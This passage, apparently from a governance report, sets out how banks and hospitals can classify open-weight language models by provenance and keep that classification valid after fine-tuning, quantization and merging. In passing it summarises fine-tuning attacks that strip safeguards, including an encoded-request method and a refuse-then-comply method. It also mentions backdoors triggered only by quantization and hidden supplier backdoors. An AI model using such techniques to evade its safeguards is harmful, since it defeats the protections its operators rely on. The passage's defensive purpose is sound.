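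Capability and verifiability conflict most in credit decisions. Suppose a bank processes 10,000 loan applications a year, and K3.1 Pro extracts the wrong income in 100 of them and Apertus in 400. If loan officers catch nine errors in ten, they would miss 10 with K3.1 Pro and 40 with Apertus. By refusing K3.1 Pro, the bank would accept 30 more wrong figures a year, each of which could lead to someone being denied a loan.

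In return, it gets some protection against a hidden fault. Suppose such a fault would cause 1,000 wrong decisions before anyone noticed, and suppose Apertus is half as likely as K3.1 Pro to have one. If *p* is the yearly chance of a fault in K3.1 Pro, refusing it prevents more errors than it causes only if

(*p* − *p*/2) × 1,000 > 30,

which means that *p* has to be above 6%. No test available today can establish whether it is. A bank that considered 6% far too high could reasonably disagree with the table.

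A European bank has less freedom to disagree, because from December 2027 it will have to document where the training data came from if it builds its own credit-scoring system. Moonshot has published little that would help. A bank anywhere could also use K3.1 Pro for tasks that have less influence on the credit decision, such as drafting letters that ask applicants for missing documents. The bank should not relabel the extraction of income figures as a medium use, because those figures are used directly in the decision.

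### Objections to the scheme

People may read a high tier as a mark of quality, much as they misread credit ratings. According to the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), a research centre at the London School of Economics, a significant cause of the 2008 financial crisis was that the market and regulators treated all AAA-rated debt as equally safe, whether it was ordinary corporate debt or a slice of repackaged mortgage securities. Tier 2 could similarly cover both Apertus 1.5 and a student's first experiment, if both came with their data.

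A busy manager will remember the tier number and forget what it stands for. A bank can reduce this danger by showing the tier with its meaning, such as "Tier 2: data published, link to weights unproven", and by keeping test results in a separate column. The conditions also help, because no tier exempts a model from tests in a medium or high use.

Another objection is that the scheme rewards developers for publishing material that helps attackers. Zingg and colleagues review evidence that attackers can use published weights, and to a lesser extent published data and training code, to make their attacks more successful. Flaws in a language model are also harder to fix than flaws in ordinary software, which developers can usually patch. The quick methods for making a model unlearn something are unreliable, and retraining is expensive.

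Most of this risk already exists in Tier 1, where attackers have the weights. Publishing the training data adds to the risk but also lets defenders see what the model learned from. A bank can limit what a successful attack could achieve and add its own filters. A criminal who runs a private copy can leave the filters out, but they still work on the bank's copy. A bank whose model reads documents from strangers might still decide that an attacker's knowledge of the training data is too great a risk, and the tiers don't account for this.

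Closed models would fail the same test, because their customers have no file to hash. They would all be in Tier 0, and the table allows no uses for that tier.

It would be odd to refuse K3.1 Pro for credit decisions because its training is undocumented and then use a closed model whose training is just as obscure. The tiers apply to model files that an institution holds, so closed models need a separate route, in which contracts, indemnities and rights to audit the supplier replace some of the missing evidence. A contract can compensate the bank for harm, but it makes a hidden fault less likely only by giving the supplier a reason to be careful. The bank should therefore apply the same conditions to both kinds of model. Where it can't keep the version from changing, it should repeat its tests often.

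A more practical complaint is that most of the capable open-weight models, including Kimi, Qwen, DeepSeek, Llama, Gemma and Mistral, would get no higher than Tier 1. The table bars them only from high uses, so a bank could still use them for most of its everyday work. But mistakes matter most in high uses, so a more capable model could do the most good there, as the income example showed.

The rule might encourage developers to publish more, although regulated institutions are a small part of their market and publishing data exposes them to lawsuits. Zingg and colleagues suggest that a middle course, such as publishing the weights and pipeline but not the data, may suit some uses best. This scheme rather crudely keeps such a model in Tier 1. Its developer could let an independent auditor examine the data and sign a report. The bank could then make an exception for a particular high use if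 a senior manager approved it and the registry recorded the auditor's findings and the measured gain over the best Tier 2 model.

### Whether country of origin should count

An institution has to consider a model's origin where the law requires it, as with the US defence ban on DeepSeek, and it can check for such laws before consulting the table. It is harder to decide whether a bank should count a Chinese or American model's origin against it when the law permits the model's use.

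The best argument for counting country of origin is that a Tier 1 model requires trust in its developer, and a government may be able to pressure that developer. CrowdStrike got weaker code from DeepSeek-R1 when its prompts mentioned Tibet, and one possible explanation is the content rules that Chinese companies must follow. A bank may also find it hard to sue a developer in another legal system, though a free download from any country may come with no promises to enforce.

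Another consideration is digital sovereignty, where Zingg and colleagues distinguish a country's control over the systems it already uses from its capacity to develop new ones or obtain them without depending too heavily on others. A downloaded model gives its user considerable control, since nobody can withdraw the file. It adds much less to the capacity to develop or obtain new systems, because the developer may never release the next version or may offer it on worse terms.

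A model's national origin is often unclear. NVIDIA, an American company, built some of its Nemotron models from Qwen's weights, and DeepSeek built some of its models from Llama's. Rules based on the publisher would treat these models in opposite ways, though both combine Chinese and American work. Poisoned web pages can end up in any developer's training data, so a bank that relaxed its tests for domestic models would take an unnecessary risk.

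Domestic origin doesn't guarantee access either. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). American banks therefore lost access to both models, although the licence requirement covered only exports to foreign persons. They could have kept using any open-weight model already on their own servers, including a Chinese one.

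It seems best to leave origin out of the tier but record it in the registry. The entry should name the country of each company that contributed weights or training, and of any known teacher model. If a new law restricts models from one country, the bank can then find the affected ones in minutes. A law could also go further and ban open-weight models, and *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) considers what such a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

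A model's country of origin can also guide testing. A bank with customers in Taiwan might run the same cases through a Chinese model with and without Taiwanese names and addresses. It should test an American model the same way, using groups that are politically sensitive in the United States.

Some institutions have reason to be stricter. A foreign government could target a company that runs a national payment system, and no test of a Tier 1 model can rule out a backdoor ordered by that government. The company could sensibly refuse Tier 1 models from developers under that government's control, even for medium uses. A European payment company could apply the same reasoning to American models.

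This argument weakens as the tier rises. If outsiders had replayed all of a model's training from published data, a government could have interfered only through data that anyone can examine, and the developer's nationality would matter much less.

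## Keeping the classification valid after the model changes

A model's tier and approved use apply to one set of files in one setup, and institutions rarely keep either unchanged. They fine-tune the model on their own documents, shrink it to run on cheaper hardware, or connect it to another database. Each change makes some, but not all, of the registry's evidence out of date.

### What survives each kind of change

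Statements about what a developer trained a model on stay true longer than statements about what the developer left out. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on web text, so any model built from Olmo 3 will always have web text in its training history. But if a hospital fine-tunes a model on patient notes, an entry saying that the training data includes no patient records becomes false. Test results go out of date most easily, because any change to the weights or the instructions can alter the model's behaviour.

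The table covers six common changes. A system prompt is a set of instructions that an institution puts before every conversation. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them, without further training.

| Change | Entries that survive | Checks to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Everything about the file, its ancestry and its training | Behaviour tests, with the new prompt |
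| New tools or data access | The same | Use class, permissions and behaviour tests, including tests with hidden instructions |
| Quantization | Ancestry and training | File hash, behaviour tests and backdoor scan |
| Fine-tuning | Ancestry and pretraining; earlier post-training entries stay as history | File hash, behaviour tests and backdoor scan, plus a new post-training entry and tier |
| Merging | Each parent's own record | Everything for the merged model, with every parent named |
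| New release under the same name | None, until a comparison shows which files changed | Everything, starting with the file hashes |

A new prompt or tool doesn't affect the provenance tier, but it can change the use class. If a bank lets its complaint-routing model issue refunds, the model's errors can now lose the bank money, even though the weights are the same. Changing only the wording of a prompt can also matter. DeepSeek-R1 produced less secure code when CrowdStrike changed the description of the customer.

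A model keeps its tier after quantization if the institution quantizes it itself. Someone else's quantized copy might contain other changes. Quantization by simple rounding involves no random choices, so an auditor with the original weights and the same software can usually repeat it and check for an exact match, which is rarely possible with training. A merged model should get the lowest tier among the models it combines.

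### How ordinary fine-tuning weakens safeguards

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the training data contains nothing harmful. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which Llama 2 7B Chat was fine-tuned on a public set of general instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests that received answers rated most harmful rose from under 1% to about 16%.

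*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reports that several later studies found the same effect with other standard datasets. It also cites 2025 research suggesting that alignment training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. A model that begins with "I can't help" usually goes on to refuse. Training on thousands of examples in which the model answers straight away could change how it begins, even if every request is harmless.

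The format of the examples may also matter. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tended to do the most damage. A bank's fee tables and numbered procedures could easily fall into this group.

Removing safeguards on purpose takes little data. The same paper cites researchers who removed GPT-4's safeguards with 340 adversarial examples. Someone reviewing a supplier's fine-tuning data might not recognise such examples. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes one attack that encodes harmful requests so that each example looks harmless. Another trains the model on harmless requests with answers that first refuse and then comply, which gets past defences that protect only the first few tokens.

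Most of this research measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. An insurer's letter-writing model may seldom receive one, and the insurer should worry more about invented policy terms or hidden instructions in a claimant's document. Refusal rates don't measure how much fine-tuning changes those problems. The insurer should therefore test the model on its own cases, as well as on public safety tests, before and after fine-tuning.

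### Why every retrained model needs its own tests

Many institutions will fine-tune their models repeatedly, for example each month as new data arrives. A good result for January's model can't be assumed to hold for February's, even if the training setup is the same, because training involves random choices such as the order of the examples.

Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, fine-tuned nine models to detect made-up answers. They used four amounts of data for each model and repeated each of the 36 setups 59 times, for 2,124 runs in all. In one setup, most runs scored about 0.97 out of 1, but roughly one in five fell below the required level, and several of those did little better than guessing.

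A bank that retrained every month with a setup like that would expect two or three failed models a year. The chance of no failures in a year would be 0.8¹², or about 7%. If the bank tested only the first model, it would probably put a failed one into use. Estimating the failure rate would take many runs. Even if 59 out of 59 succeeded, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 5%.

These failures concern accuracy on one task, so they don't show how often fine-tuning damages alignment. Institutions can't look up either rate. Choi and colleagues surveyed the model cards of 300 fine-tuned language models and found that none reported how often training failed. The registry should therefore attach test results and approvals to the hash of each trained model, not to the training setup.

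### What quantization does to refusals

Storing a model at 4 bits per weight means rounding each weight to one of sixteen values. This uses no new data, but an institution's earlier safety results may not apply to the smaller model, even if it still writes well.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested that shortcut on 51 combinations of model and storage format. In nine of them, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while text quality held steady or improved. The largest drop was in a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 1B, whose main quality score rose by about 8 points. A bank that checked only quality would probably have approved that copy.

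Quantization can also make a model refuse more. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested 400 jailbreak prompts on Llama 3.2 3B and a 4-bit copy. The original complied with 45.0% of them and the copy with 34.8%. The two differed on 67 prompts, of which the original complied with 54 and the copy with 13. If quantization had no overall effect, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a million trials.

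The copy also appeared to refuse more harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, so it had not simply become safer. Qwen2.5 3B changed in the opposite way. When Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant answer, the original continued into harmful content 18.0% of the time and the 4-bit copy did so 24.2% of the time. A third model showed no significant change.

To find out why, Kaya replaced the rounding errors with random errors of the same size. On average these had almost no effect, so the shifts depended on the exact pattern of rounding. Neither the number of bits nor a standard measure of how well the model predicts text was enough to identify which copies had changed. Halving Llama's rounding errors barely changed that measure, yet the model's rate of complying with jailbreaks was still 5.8 percentage points lower than the original's.

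Copies stored at 8 bits showed no significant shift in the overall rate, though the verdict changed on 3–10% of individual prompts. A single changed answer is therefore weak evidence that quantization did harm, and an institution should compare rates on the same prompts. The 4-bit format Q4_K_M changed the refusal rate by less than 3 points in Kadadekar's tests and caused no significant shift in Kaya's. It is a sensible first choice among 4-bit formats, but Kadadekar still rejected one of the six models stored that way.

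All these models had about 7 billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones may respond differently. A bank that quantizes Kimi K3.1 Pro to run it on less hardware should run its complaint tests on the quantized copy. It should also repeat the backdoor scan, because researchers have built models that behave well at full precision and misbehave only after quantization.

### When a modifier becomes a provider under EU law

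An institution that modifies a general-purpose model can become its provider under the EU AI Act and take on some of the original developer's duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply this only to modifications that significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses one-third as much computation as training the original model did.

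Suppose a bank fine-tunes the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 50,000 letters of 1,000 tokens each, and goes through them three times. That makes 150 million tokens. With the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the bank's training takes

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10⁸) ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁹ operations.

Training the original model on about 6 trillion tokens took roughly 1.2 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, so the threshold is about 3.8 × 10²³. The bank's training compute is below that by a factor of 13,000. To reach the threshold, the bank would have to train on about 2 trillion tokens, or 2 billion letters.

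If the bank doesn't know how much computation the original model took and can't estimate it, the threshold is one-third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and one-third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. The bank's run is less than a thousandth of the lower figure. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission says those who modify a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

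A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it added. If the original model has systemic risk, however, the modifier also takes on the duties for such models. The Commission can fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Under the guidelines, even a model kept in-house counts as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect people's rights in the EU. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warns companies not to assume that in-house models are out of scope.

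Merging is harder to assess. Under the guidelines, a merged model's training compute includes the compute used to train all the models combined in it. A merge of two unrelated models that each took 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train would therefore exceed the Act's 10²⁵ threshold for presuming systemic risk. It is less clear whether shared pretraining should be counted twice when both models descend from the same base model. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such questions.

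Under a separate rule, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system, such as one used for credit scoring, becomes its provider, regardless of how much computation the modification uses. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a proposal by Hacker and Holweg to count larger fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from feedback as substantial modifications, but not system prompts or minor fine-tuning.

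The one-third threshold is a poor guide to whether a model still behaves as it did before it was changed. Training on 340 examples was enough to remove GPT-4's safeguards, and this took a tiny fraction of the computation used to train the original model. A bank whose changes fall far below the legal threshold may still need to repeat every behaviour test.

### Finding every descendant of a flawed model

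The developer of an open-weight model can't install a fix on users' machines or delete their copies. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, according to Casper and colleagues. An institution therefore has to learn of a flaw, find the affected models and repair or withdraw them itself.

Suppose a hospital uses five related models:

- **Base**, downloaded from its developer, answers staff questions.
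  - **Base-4bit**, the hospital's own quantized copy, drafts internal notes.
  - **Clinic**, a supplier's fine-tuned version of Base, summarises referrals.
    - **Letters**, the hospital's fine-tuned version of Clinic, writes to patients.
  - **Router**, another supplier's fine-tuned version of Base, sorts incoming messages.

If each registry entry lists the hashes of the model's parents, the hospital can use the registry to carry out a recall. When Base has a flaw, the hospital looks up every model whose parent is Base, then every model whose parent is one of those, and continues until it finds no more. This identifies all five models. Searching its servers for Base's hash would find only exact copies of Base, because the other four files have different hashes.

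Now suppose that the flaw is in Clinic, perhaps a backdoor from the supplier's training data. The search returns Clinic and Letters. But Router's supplier had averaged its own fine-tuned model, *F*, with Clinic and told nobody. Router then contains half of Clinic's changes to the base model:

Router − Base = ½ (Clinic − Base) + ½ (*F* − Base).

The hospital would leave Router running. An ordinary ancestry test wouldn't help, because Router and Clinic share an origin whether or not anyone merged them. With all three files, the hospital could subtract Base's weights from both models and see whether the differences resemble each other. It would also need other fine-tuned versions of Base, to learn how much resemblance to expect without a merge. Even then, it would have to suspect Clinic first. Supplier contracts should therefore require a list of every model whose weights the supplier used.

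Further training sometimes removes a backdoor, so a descendant doesn't always inherit the flaw. The hospital should still restrict all the affected models first and then test them, starting with those that could do the most harm. In this example, staff would take over writing letters to patients while the hospital tested Letters with the reported trigger. The search should also cover models trained on a flawed model's answers, which can pass on some of its traits.

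Language models are hard to patch, so the lasting solution is usually a different model or a corrected release, which the hospital has to classify from the start. Until then, a filter or tighter permissions may be enough. The hospital should keep one copy of the withdrawn file offline so it can investigate past decisions if a patient complains.

### Events that reopen a classification

US bank guidance already expects continued monitoring of the models it covers, but some reasons to review a model come from outside the institution. A registry could reopen an entry when:

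- the hash of any deployed file changes;
- the system prompt, tools, data access or use changes;
- somebody reports a flaw in the model, one of its ancestors or a model whose answers it learned from;
- the developer publishes new information about the training, or corrects what it said before;
- the model's error rate in use rises above the pass mark;
- a relevant law or licence changes;
- a better test becomes available, such as a backdoor scanner proven on larger models, which the institution can run on the file it already holds.
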